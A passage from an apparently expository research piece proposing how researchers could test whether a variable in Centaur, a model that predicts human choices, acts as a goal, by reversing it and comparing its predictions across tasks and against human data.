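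The same method could test for a task goal. If researchers reversed a variable that represented wanting points, Centaur should predict that people will choose the worse slot machine and reject the trees that earn points in the gardening task. Its predictions in the odd-one-out task, which has no points, should stay the same. Feedback would also help to distinguish a goal from a belief. More outcomes should correct the error if the researchers had changed only Centaur's estimate of how many points one machine gives, but should strengthen the preference for the worse machine if they had reversed the goal.

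Where possible, researchers should also use data from people to determine the expected shifts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that an observer can only partly infer an agent's model of the world from its behavior, which limits how well the observer can predict what the agent will do after conditions change. Researchers could instruct new participants to lose as many points as possible, then check whether Centaur's altered predictions fit those participants' choices better than its original predictions do.

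No one appears to have run this test on Centaur. A failure would be hard to interpret, since the model might represent the same goal separately for each task, or the change might push its activations into a state that never normally occurs. A success would be good evidence that one variable acts like a goal in many of Centaur's predictions. To call it a goal, researchers would still need an assumption about people, because reversing how a simulated person decides would change the predictions in the same way as reversing what that person wants.
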